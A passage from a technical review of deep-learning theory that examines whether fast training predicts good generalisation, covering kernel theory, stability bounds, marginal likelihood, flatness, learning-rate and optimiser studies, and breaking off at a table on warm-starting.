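The theory assumes that width is much larger than depth, that the learning rate is small and that the kernel stays fixed. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, checked the last assumption by comparing ordinary training with the fixed-kernel solution on MNIST. These are the test accuracies of fully connected networks that start on the critical line:

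| Layers | Activation function | Fixed kernel (%) | Ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rectifier | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | Tanh | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| 30 | Rectifier | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| 30 | Tanh | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| 300 | Rectifier | about 10 | 98.1 |
| 300 | Tanh | about 10 | 98.5 |

The fixed kernel predicts performance on new data well at 30 layers but is useless at 300. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the slow 1/l decay explains why critical networks with thousands of layers still generalise. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the fixed kernel already fails at 300 layers. Ordinary training probably succeeds partly because it changes the kernel.

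Residual networks also failed with a fixed kernel at 300 layers and succeeded with ordinary training. Hayou and colleagues showed that multiplying the contribution of block l by 1/√l slows the decline of the kernel, then tried this scaling in ordinary training on CIFAR-100. A 104-layer residual network reached 56.4% test accuracy after 10 epochs with the scaling and 47.0% without it. After 160 epochs, the lead had shrunk to 1.4 points. Hayou and colleagues could not tell whether the kernel accounted for the improvement.

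In the lazy regime, the kernel stays fixed and features barely change during training. Practical networks are often far from this regime. Lavie and colleagues explain that when features change, the kernel adapts to the task, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Huang and Deng (2026) report in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that research has shifted from the lazy regime towards theories of feature learning.

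The label "lazy" may be too strong. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that although each neuron in a very wide network barely changes, the combined change across a layer does not vanish. They also proved that very deep rectifier networks can avoid the collapse to input-independent predictions if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with dataset size. The collapse therefore results partly from increasing depth while keeping the dataset fixed.

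Predictions close to zero can still be useful for classification, where only their sign matters. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, studied infinitely wide and deep networks without biases. Depending on the activation function, such a network copies the label of the nearest training example, always predicts the most common class, or takes a vote weighted by distance. With specially chosen activation functions, the weighted vote reaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows. Rectifier networks always predict the most common class, which is no better than guessing when all classes are equally common. These results ignore the random output that a network has before training, which in a single network could be much larger than a very small signal.

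### Bad solutions in ordinary networks

Standard architectures can memorise true labels without extreme depth or a fixed kernel. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made this happen by changing only the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. After a network had memorised these copies, they trained it on the original images with the true labels.

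From the bad start, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD still reached 100% training accuracy, as it did from an ordinary random start. Its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from the random start. Both networks had zero training error, so both had found global minima, points where the training error cannot be lower. The bad start did not slow training either, so neither the final training error nor the speed of fitting would have revealed the 29-point difference in test accuracy.

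Plain SGD seems to have made only the repairs it needed. From the bad start, the weights changed by 0.21 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Common additions to SGD largely prevented the problem:

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start (%) | Test accuracy, bad start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
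| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation matters more than people had thought, because it steers the search as well as penalising complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues had found that it made only a modest difference, with random crops and weight decay raising the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75% to 89.05%. The two findings are compatible because regularisation helps only a little from an ordinary start, where plain SGD already finds a fairly good solution, but far more from a bad start. Momentum is not usually considered a regulariser, yet on its own it removed nearly all the damage caused by a bad start, so the choice of optimiser can also determine which of many perfect fits a network reaches.

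The bad start was deliberate, and nothing suggests that standard initialisations lead to such poor solutions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that memorising random labels can help or hurt a network that later learns from different images. Memorisation hurts when the later layers become too specialised in the random task.

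## Why might fast training lead to good generalisation?

Several theoretical arguments suggest that a network that trains quickly will generalise well, but whether they apply depends on why it trains quickly. Fewer steps give the weights less opportunity to adapt to individual examples. In very wide networks, labels that are quick to learn also require smaller changes to the weights. In linear models, the speed of learning from new examples is closely tied to a standard Bayesian score for comparing models. None of these arguments fully covers ordinary deep networks, where the most plausible explanation is that updates that improve predictions for many examples at once produce both fast training and good generalisation.

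### Fewer steps, less dependence on each example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, base their argument on uniform stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. Let S and S′ be two training sets of n examples that differ in only one, and let f(A(S); z) be the loss on an example z after algorithm A has trained on S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of sets and every z,

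E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

where E averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the network has never seen the old example, so its loss on that example measures test performance. Stability limits how much this loss can differ from the loss when the example was in the training set. This holds for every training example, so it also holds for their average.

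To show that SGD is stable, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same initial weights and the same random choices. Each step uses one example. With probability 1/n it is the one that differs, and the two sets of weights then move apart by at most 2ηL, where η is the step size and L is the largest possible size of the gradient. Otherwise both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and η is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature, such a step cannot push the runs further apart. A distance d between the weights changes the loss by at most L × d, so after T steps

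generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

With L = 1, n = 50,000 and 100,000 steps of size 0.01 (two epochs), the step sizes add up to 1,000 and the bound is 0.04. After 100 epochs the bound would be 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even a step on the same example can push the two runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ, where β is the largest curvature. Repeated over many steps, this could make the distance grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by requiring the step size at step t to be no larger than c/t, for some constant c. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually takes a long time, and by then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

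ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1))

This bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it depends heavily on the curvature. With c = L = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 100,000, it is 0.018 for β = 1 and 0.75 for β = 9.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that it may make sense to design architectures on which SGD converges fastest to a desired error. They also suggest choosing between models by how quickly each reaches a low training error.

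"Train faster, generalize better" measured stability directly by training pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text dataset. The distance between the paired networks grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the theoretical bounds are pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap often rose together. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, although networks that take smaller steps have usually also learned less by a given epoch.

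### What the stability bound cannot distinguish

The bound limits the generalisation gap, not the test error. An untrained network has no gap on average but is useless. Fast training therefore helps only if it lets the network reach the same training loss in fewer steps. Many comparisons instead train every architecture for the same number of epochs with the same step sizes. The bound is then identical for all architectures unless they differ in L or β, even if one has a training loss of 0.1 and another has 1. The faster network still has a better guarantee on test loss, but only because it fits the training data better.

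The bound also doesn't depend on the labels, because uniform stability has to hold for every possible dataset, including one with random labels. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small Inception network that memorised random labels had a generalisation gap of 90 points, so if the loss is the classification error, ε must be at least about 0.9 for a run of that length. The same ε applies to an equally long run on the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points.

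Total step size is also a poor guide to generalisation in practice. In the experiments by Bjorck and colleagues, a residual network with batch normalisation had a much larger generalisation gap at a learning rate of 0.0001 than at 0.1. At the smaller rate, 2,400 epochs add up to the same total step size as 2.4 epochs at the larger one, so the convex bound would be lower at the smaller rate. This suggests that the bound can rank runs in the wrong order, though it does not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit and does not cover these networks.

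An upper limit also cannot show that slow training is harmful, so Hardt and colleagues leave open whether models trained for many steps must generalise worse than those trained for few.

### Labels that are easy to learn

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found a quantity that depends on the labels and links training speed to generalisation. They studied networks with one very wide hidden layer of rectifiers, and trained only the weights into that layer, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. A fixed matrix H then governs training, as in the theory of the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′ of length 1, its entry is

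H(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (π − arccos(x · x′)) / (2π)

Let λ_i and v_i be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H for the n training examples, and let y be the list of their labels. After k steps with learning rate η, the squared training error is approximately

Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)²ᵏ (v_i · y)²

The part of the labels that lies along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is therefore quick to learn. Once the network has fitted the training data, its test loss is at most

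√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i · y)²/λ_i

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The same projections of the labels, v_i · y, appear in both formulas. Labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues make training fast and the bound small.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the label vector y has norm 1. If y lies along the first eigenvector, yᵀH⁻¹y is 1, and gradient descent with η = 1 fits the labels in one step. If y lies along the second, yᵀH⁻¹y is 100, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 460 steps. Even a small component in the slow direction has a large effect, since moving just 1% of y's squared norm there raises yᵀH⁻¹y from 1 to 1.99.

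The distance the weights move during training explains the connection. It is at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y). This bound is 1 for the first set of labels and 10 for the second. Networks whose weights stay near their starting point can compute only a limited range of functions. If such a network fits the training labels, the fit is unlikely to be an accident, so it should carry over to new data.

Arora and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains why random labels take longer to fit. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the measure rose and closely followed the trend in test error. It can be computed without any training and does not depend on the network's width.

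However, the theorems require extremely wide networks. In the theorem on training speed, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10²¹ neurons before counting other factors. The experiments also compare different labels for one network, whereas choosing an architecture means comparing different networks on the same labels.

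Fast training alone is not enough for a good bound. If the training inputs were all at right angles, H would be half the identity matrix, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 would fit any labels in one step. But for labels of 1 and −1, yᵀH⁻¹y would always be 2n, so the bound would be 2 for both true and random labels. Very deep chaotic networks behave similarly, memorising each example separately. In this theory, fitting the true labels quickly is a good sign only if the network would fit most other labels slowly.

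### Learning speed as a Bayesian score

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, point out that this measure resembles part of the marginal likelihood, a standard score for comparing Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights θ before it sees any data. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model would generate the dataset D if its weights came at random from the prior:

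P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ

The rules of probability allow us to add the examples one at a time. If D_i is example i and D_<i stands for all the examples before it, then

log P(D) = Σ_i log P(D_i | D_<i)

Each term in the log marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts an example after learning from only the earlier ones. With the sign reversed, each term is a loss, and the sum of these losses is the area under a learning curve that plots loss against the number of examples seen. A model that needs fewer examples to predict well has a smaller area under this curve and therefore a higher marginal likelihood.

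For instance, suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 to the correct answers for four successive examples. The area is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 1.21. Another model assigns 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, for an area of 1.95. Both predict the last example equally well, but the first model learned sooner, and its marginal likelihood is about twice as high.

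The marginal likelihood of a large network is usually impossible to compute exactly. For linear models, Lyle and colleagues show that gradient descent can estimate it. They start from random weights, train to convergence on the examples seen so far, record the loss on the next example, and add that example to the training set. The sum of the recorded losses gives a lower bound on log P(D), and combining the predictions of several models with different random starts tightens the bound. The method also works for infinitely wide networks. In a test with 15 useful features and 15 noise features, the estimates and the exact marginal likelihood were all highest for the model that used only the useful features.

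Speed here means how few examples a model needs, not how few gradient steps, because the model trains to convergence each time it receives a new example. Ordinary training does not work this way, but Lyle and colleagues conjectured that the sum of training losses would still predict generalisation. They used SGD to train several small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks differed in depth, width and filter size. Over ten runs of each network, a lower sum of training losses correlated strongly with a lower test loss.

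In the same experiment, a linear layer learned to combine the networks' predictions and gave more weight to the networks with lower test error. Lyle and colleagues found a similar pattern inside single networks, where the final layer gave larger weights to the units that best predicted the labels during training. They suggest that this may help explain why SGD tends to find solutions that generalise.

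*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes the FashionMNIST experiment as a small-scale proof of concept, but later work on architecture search found the same pattern in much larger sets of networks. The theorem does not explain these results, because it concerns the model's loss on each example before training on that example. SGD normally uses each example many times, so from the second epoch onwards a network can reduce its training losses by memorising.

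### When the score and test performance disagree

Even an exact marginal likelihood can favour a model that generalises worse. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, whereas test performance depends on the model after it has learned from the data. A model with a vague prior predicts poorly at first, which permanently lowers its marginal likelihood, even if it soon learns to predict very well.

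The four-example calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a third model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. It learns almost everything it needs from a single example, but its area is 4.81, far worse than the slow learner's 1.95. Nearly all of that area comes from the first prediction. Lotfi and colleagues show that faster learning guarantees a higher marginal likelihood only if the models start with equally good predictions.

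The marginal likelihood can favour a model that generalises worse. One experiment fitted curves made of sine and cosine waves to 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies. A model with nine frequencies recovered the curve well, while a model with only three was too simple. Yet the log marginal likelihood was higher for the three-frequency model (53.8) than for the nine-frequency model (28.9). With more than 50 data points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better, but the marginal likelihood favoured the three-frequency model until there were 297.

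Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the predictions for later examples. With roughly the first 85 points left out, it strongly favoured the nine-frequency model. In the four-example calculation, leaving out the first two predictions reduces the area to 0.10 for the third model and 0.56 for the slow learner, which ranks them correctly.

Lotfi and colleagues found similar reversals among neural networks on CIFAR-10. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet did better than ResNet-18 and VGG19 with little data but worse with more. Across six architectures, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with test performance on small datasets and negatively on larger ones. The conditional marginal likelihood always correlated positively with test performance.

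Another comparison ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks. The correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was positive when the prior kept the weights close to zero, and negative when the prior was vague. The prior had little effect on test accuracy itself. Part of the disagreement may come from the approximation to the marginal likelihood, which heavily penalises networks with many weights.

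Unequal starts matter less for the sum of training losses in SGD, because most classifiers begin close to random guessing, which with ten classes gives a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. But learning curves can still cross later, as they did for the CIFAR-10 architectures, so a network that leads early in training may finish behind.

### Updates that help many examples

Lyle offers an explanation for the link that does not need Bayesian inference. Suppose SGD trains on one example at a time. The loss on example k just before the network first trains on it is

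loss on k = initial loss on k + Σ_(j<k) I(j, k)

where I(j, k) is the change in the loss on k caused by the update on an earlier example j. Lyle calls this effect interference, although it can be helpful. For small steps, it depends on how well the gradients of the two examples agree:

I(j, k) ≈ −η × (gradient for j) · (gradient for k)

If the gradients point in similar directions, the update on j also lowers the loss on k. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, it raises the loss.

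If all losses start at 2.3 and each update lowers the loss on every other example by 0.01, the 99 updates before the hundredth example reduce its loss to 1.31. If each update lowered the loss only on its own example, the loss on the hundredth would still be 2.3. This is why fast training and good generalisation nearly coincide in one-pass training.

In later epochs the network has already seen every training example, so its loss on those examples can fall without an equal fall on new data. Lyle tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 with a variety of architectures, comparing how individual minibatch updates changed the loss on the same minibatch, on 5,000 other training images and on 5,000 validation images. The changes on the two larger sets were almost the same, even after several epochs, so the benefit to other training images was still a good estimate of the benefit to new ones. But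 the loss fell much more on the minibatch used for the update. From the second epoch on, this learning specific to the minibatch also contributes to training speed.

Gradient agreement also suggests when training speed should predict generalisation. If one architecture trains faster than another because its updates on one example help more on others, it should generalise better. Lyle warns that speed can be a poor predictor when comparing dropout or weight decay settings, which affect training speed in other ways. It may also be a poor predictor when comparing optimisers or learning rates, since these can change how much a step reduces the loss on the current minibatch without changing how much it helps other examples.

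*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) shows the same effect when the amount of data changes. At the dataset sizes where a model began to generalise on an algorithmic task, adding examples could reduce the number of updates it needed to reach 98% training accuracy, even though it had more to fit. This is probably because even a partly learned rule accounts for many examples, leaving fewer to memorise. Beyond a certain size, though, extra data increased the number of updates needed to reach a given validation accuracy.

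### Flatness

Flatness could also cause both fast training and good generalisation. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A flatter surface allows larger steps, which can speed up training. A flat minimum may also generalise better because the test loss surface differs slightly from the training loss surface, and a small shift between them changes the loss less where both are flat.

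*Can Network Flatness Explain the Training Speed-Generalisation Connection?* (2021) tested whether flatness causes both fast training and good generalisation. This explanation seemed to hold only when the gradient estimates were moderately noisy and training used either no data transformations or a method that averages the network's outputs before computing the final probabilities. An explanation that depends on these conditions is unlikely to account for the whole connection between training speed and generalisation.

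The link between flatness and generalisation is uncertain. Rescaling the layers of a rectifier network can change its measured flatness without changing its outputs, so flatness alone cannot determine test error. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, 2026) proves that the two are still connected in some two-layer networks. When the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, a natural class of solutions fits the training data perfectly but generalises badly, and no rescaling can make these solutions nearly as flat as the flattest ones. The result concerns only the flattest solutions, which training may not reach.

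Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, varied the regularisation of several kinds of network and compared a range of flatness measures with performance on new data. None of the measures had the expected positive correlation with generalisation, and the correlation was often negative.

The learning rate could also make flatness look more important than it is. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the largest curvature tends to settle near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a network trained with a larger learning rate will often end in a flatter region. Larger learning rates can also speed up training, and they improved generalisation in the experiments by Bjorck and colleagues. Flatness might therefore accompany fast training and good generalisation without causing either.

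*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives results on both training and generalisation within one mathematical framework. In its analysis of training, the speed of minibatch SGD depends on a "gradient correlation factor", which combines the effects of the data, the batch size and the architecture. The generalisation bounds depend instead on how much information the network discards, how large the loss can become and how uncertain the labels remain given the network's features. Because these quantities differ, faster convergence in this framework does not by itself guarantee a smaller generalisation gap.

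*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that most theories linking the course of training to generalisation assume special architectures, simplified data or idealised training. How test error changes during the training of a general network remains largely unresolved.

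## When does faster training go with worse generalisation?

Faster training often goes with worse generalisation when the speed comes from weaker regularisation, a small initial learning rate or initial weights already trained on part of the data. The pattern is clearest when every network trains until it fits its training data equally well. If all networks train for the same number of epochs instead, the faster ones fit more of the data, which can hide a larger generalisation gap. Speed itself does not seem to be the cause, since some changes make training faster without reducing accuracy on new data.

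### Training speed in 2,187 networks

The largest study of the question is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gives 2,187 combinations. Every network used batch normalisation, and none used data augmentation.

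Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training set reached 0.01. They excluded the networks that never reached this threshold, which were fewer than 5% of the total. The rest classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so their generalisation gap was within one percentage point of their test error.

Jiang and colleagues counted the steps each network took to bring its training loss down to 0.1 and compared this count with the generalisation gap at the end of training. Over all the networks, Kendall's coefficient was −0.264, so slower networks tended to have smaller gaps. The researchers also calculated the coefficient within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged it over the groups. The last column converts each average into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

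| Setting that differs | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs in which the slower network had the smaller gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.861 | 93 |
| Batch size | −0.664 | 83 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 | 81 |
| Learning rate | −0.255 | 63 |
| Optimiser | −0.030 | 52 |
| Width | +0.043 | 48 |
| Depth | +0.440 | 28 |

More dropout and more weight decay each made training slower and the generalisation gap smaller. People use both to limit overfitting, and the slower training is a side effect, so these two rows don't show that slower training itself reduces the gap.

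The batch-size figure is hard to interpret because a step covers a different number of images at each batch size. The networks used batches of 32, 64 or 128 images. If two networks each needed 20 epochs on 50,000 images, the one with batches of 32 would take 31,250 steps and the one with batches of 128 about 7,800. The first would look four times slower even though both learned equally fast per image. Smaller batches also gave smaller gaps, and ranking the networks by batch size alone gives a coefficient of 0.652, almost the same strength as the step count's, so the step count probably added nothing here.

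For depth, the coefficient had the opposite sign, at +0.440. In about 95% of pairs that differed only in depth, the deeper network had the smaller generalisation gap. Together, these figures imply that the deeper network also needed fewer steps in at least two-thirds of the pairs. The networks had roughly 7, 13 or 25 layers and used batch normalisation, so they were probably too shallow for the degradation problem to appear. Each step also takes more computation in a deeper network, so fewer steps may not mean less computation overall.

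These signs fit Lyle's warning that speed can be a poor guide when comparing dropout or weight decay settings. They also show the limits of the stability bound, which gives a better guarantee for runs with fewer steps. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and found a stronger version of the same pattern, with −0.912 for dropout and +0.956 for depth.

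Only the early part of training was related to the gap. The number of steps needed to reduce the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relationship with it (−0.088).

Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of training speed from the effect of the settings. They measured how much knowing which of two networks trained more slowly helps in guessing which has the larger generalisation gap, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (complete certainty). The value was 0.050 with nothing else known. It rose to 0.105 when the depths of both networks were known, because depth works in the opposite direction to the other settings. It fell to 0.013 with the least favourable choice of up to two known settings. Training speed therefore gives only a little information about generalisation.

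A measure of flatness did better, with an overall coefficient of 0.484 and a value of 0.054 on that last test. It measures how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no such relationship for the flatness measures they tested, so this one's success may depend on how it scales the changes or on which networks were compared.

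### Fixed epochs or fixed loss?

Jiang and colleagues stopped every network at the same training loss so that faster networks would not have the advantage of fitting the training data more closely. When they instead stopped every network after the same number of epochs or steps, the faster networks reached a lower training loss, and that loss alone could predict much of the result.

Comparing two networks after the same number of epochs can give the opposite ranking to comparing them at the same training error. Suppose that after 20 epochs a fast network has a training error of 0.5% and a generalisation gap of 12 points, while a slow one has a training error of 9% and a gap of 6 points. The fast network has the lower test error, 12.5% against 15%. If the slow network then trains until its training error is also 0.5%, and its gap grows to 10 points, its test error is 10.5%, lower than the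 fast network's. The first comparison is relevant to someone who can train for only 20 epochs, and the second to someone who wants to know which network generalises better once it has learned the training set.

Even a small difference in the final loss matters. The networks in the study did not all stop at a loss of exactly 0.01, because constantly checking the loss on the whole training set would have taken too much computation. The slight remaining variation still had a coefficient of 0.149 with the generalisation gap.

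Networks with the same training loss can also generalise differently. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) trained copies of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled, then on the correct labels. They compared the copies at a training loss of about 0.006, where all had zero training error. Copies that had started with more shuffled labels did worse on test images. Starting from larger random weights had a similar effect.

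Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy depends on the size of the outputs as well as on which output is largest. In a rectifier network with five layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 32. If the network already classifies every training image correctly, this pushes the loss towards zero without changing any of the classifications. When Liao and colleagues rescaled every layer to the same size, their networks' training losses, which had been equal, now differed and predicted the test losses almost perfectly.

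This also makes step counts harder to interpret. A network whose weights grow quickly can reach a given loss sooner without having learned anything more general. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, which may be one reason it slowed training in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

### Averages can hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues criticise the study in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) because averaging over many settings can make a measure look better than it is. They trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, again stopping at a cross-entropy of 0.01. For each pair of combinations that differed in one setting, they checked how often a measure correctly predicted which network had the larger gap.

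Each of the 24 measures tested ranked the two networks wrongly every time for at least one pair of combinations, even though some measures did well on average.

None of the 24 measures was of training speed. They used the number of weights, the confidence of the network's answers, the size of the weights or the flatness of the minimum, so the result doesn't directly test whether speed predicts generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues also did not vary dropout, weight decay or batch size, the three settings with the strongest relationships in the earlier study. But their criticism clearly applies to speed. The average of −0.279 over the seven settings combines −0.861 for dropout with +0.440 for depth, so anyone who used it to choose a depth would usually choose badly.

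When two networks differ only slightly in test error, which one does better is partly luck. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed comparisons where the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, only 328 of their 4,000 comparisons of width remained. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their pairs this way, so their near-zero coefficient for width may mostly reflect noise.

The depth result may not carry over to other networks either. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, but Dziugaite and colleagues later found none. One possible reason is that most of the networks in the first study used dropout and none in the second did.

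### Large initial learning rates

People usually train image classifiers with a large learning rate and then reduce (anneal) it. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) compares initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01 for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Until the first reduction at epoch 60, the network with the smaller rate was ahead on both the training and the validation images. Soon after the reduction, the network with the larger rate overtook it on the validation images. Someone choosing between the runs at epoch 50 would therefore have picked the one that later generalised worse, even if they had used validation accuracy rather than training loss.

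Their explanation is that the two rates make the network learn things in a different order. They prove this for a two-layer network on artificial data with two patterns. A straight boundary separates the classes in the noisy pattern, but finding it accurately takes many examples. The clean pattern has only three directions, close together, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. No straight boundary can separate these classes, but a network can memorise the three directions from a few examples.

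In the training set, 20% of examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one and 60% both. At a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the clean pattern. It can then classify 80% of the examples correctly, and the 60% that contain both patterns provide little further training signal for the noisy one. The network has to learn the noisy pattern from the remaining 20%.

At a large learning rate, the steps are too noisy for the network to pick out the fine differences in the clean pattern. It first learns the noisy pattern, from all the examples that contain it, and memorises the clean one after the rate is annealed. With 50,000 examples, a network trained at the large rate learns the noisy pattern from 40,000 of them, while one trained at the small rate learns it from only 10,000. Both networks eventually fit the training data, but the one trained at the small rate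 does worse on new examples that contain only the noisy pattern.

Li, Wei and Ma tested the idea on real images by adding a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 pictures. With a small learning rate, the network memorised the patch immediately and did worse on pictures without it. With a large rate, it did not memorise the patch until after annealing. A small learning rate also worked, both in theory and in experiments, when they added noise inside the network and reduced it partway through training. This suggests that the benefit comes from the noise rather than the step size.

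Lowering the learning rate does not always speed up training. The training loss falls faster per epoch at 0.01 than at 0.1, but the much smaller rate that Bjorck and colleagues tried slowed training and still widened the generalisation gap.

### Adaptive optimisers

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones, which often speeds up early training. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that this can also lead to solutions that generalise worse.

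Their example is a linear model with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit perfectly. The first feature of each example equals its label, 1 or −1, and is the only useful one. The next two features always equal 1. An example labelled 1 also has one feature that occurs in no other example, and an example labelled −1 has five.

Suppose the training set has 60 positive and 40 negative examples. Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This fit gives the useful feature a weight of 0.98 and the two constant features 0.007 each. For a new example, the output is 0.99 if the label is 1 and −0.96 if it is −1, so the model classifies every new example correctly.

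The adaptive methods also fit the training set perfectly, but they give every feature that occurs in the training set a weight of 0.25 or −0.25, so a feature that occurs in a single example counts as much as the useful one. The output for a new example is 0.75 if the label is 1 and 0.25 if it is −1, so the model classifies every new example as positive.

The results on real tasks were less extreme. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65% for SGD and 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The adaptive methods had lower training error at first. From about epoch 50, SGD had lower test error even though its training error was still higher, so for a while the faster optimiser clearly generalised worse. By epoch 100, SGD also had lower training error, so the final difference of about 2 points partly reflects how well the methods fit the training data.

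On a sentence-parsing task, training and test performance diverged for longer. Adam reached its best score on held-out sentences, 91.11, after 6 epochs, while SGD took 18 epochs to match it. Adam's score on the training sentences kept improving long after epoch 6, but SGD reached a higher held-out score, 91.24, at epoch 31. The difference is small, and Adam would have been the better choice for a ten-epoch run.

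The tuning in these experiments may have disadvantaged the adaptive methods. Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and its decay schedule but left the other settings at their defaults. Because CIFAR-10 had no separate validation set, they chose the settings with the lowest training loss, which does not measure generalisation.

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues show that changing the range of settings searched can reverse the ranking of optimisers. Adam adds a constant, usually small, to the number it divides by. If that constant is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. Well-tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, and in their experiments none of the popular adaptive methods did worse.

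Adam's reputation for poor generalisation on images therefore came partly from how people tuned it. This does not refute the linear example, since Adam may match momentum on some tasks only because tuning has made it less adaptive.

Jiang and colleagues' study supports this. They tuned each optimiser separately and set Adam's constant to 0.001, far above the usual 0.00000001. They then tested the common belief that momentum gives the smallest generalisation gap, followed by Adam and then RMSProp. At equal training loss, the coefficient was −0.055, so the expected order did not appear.

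*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) also tunes the learning rate and momentum for both Adam and SGD, but it compares their final losses. It therefore measures which optimiser fits better, not which one generalises better when both fit equally well.

### Warm starts

When new data arrive, a warm start continues training a network from its old weights rather than starting again from random ones. Training finishes much sooner, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm starts tend to lower accuracy on unseen data.

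They trained models on half of the training set until they converged, then continued on the whole set. For comparison, they trained the same models on the whole set from random weights. These are the validation accuracies with Adam:

| Model | Dataset | Random start (%) | Warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
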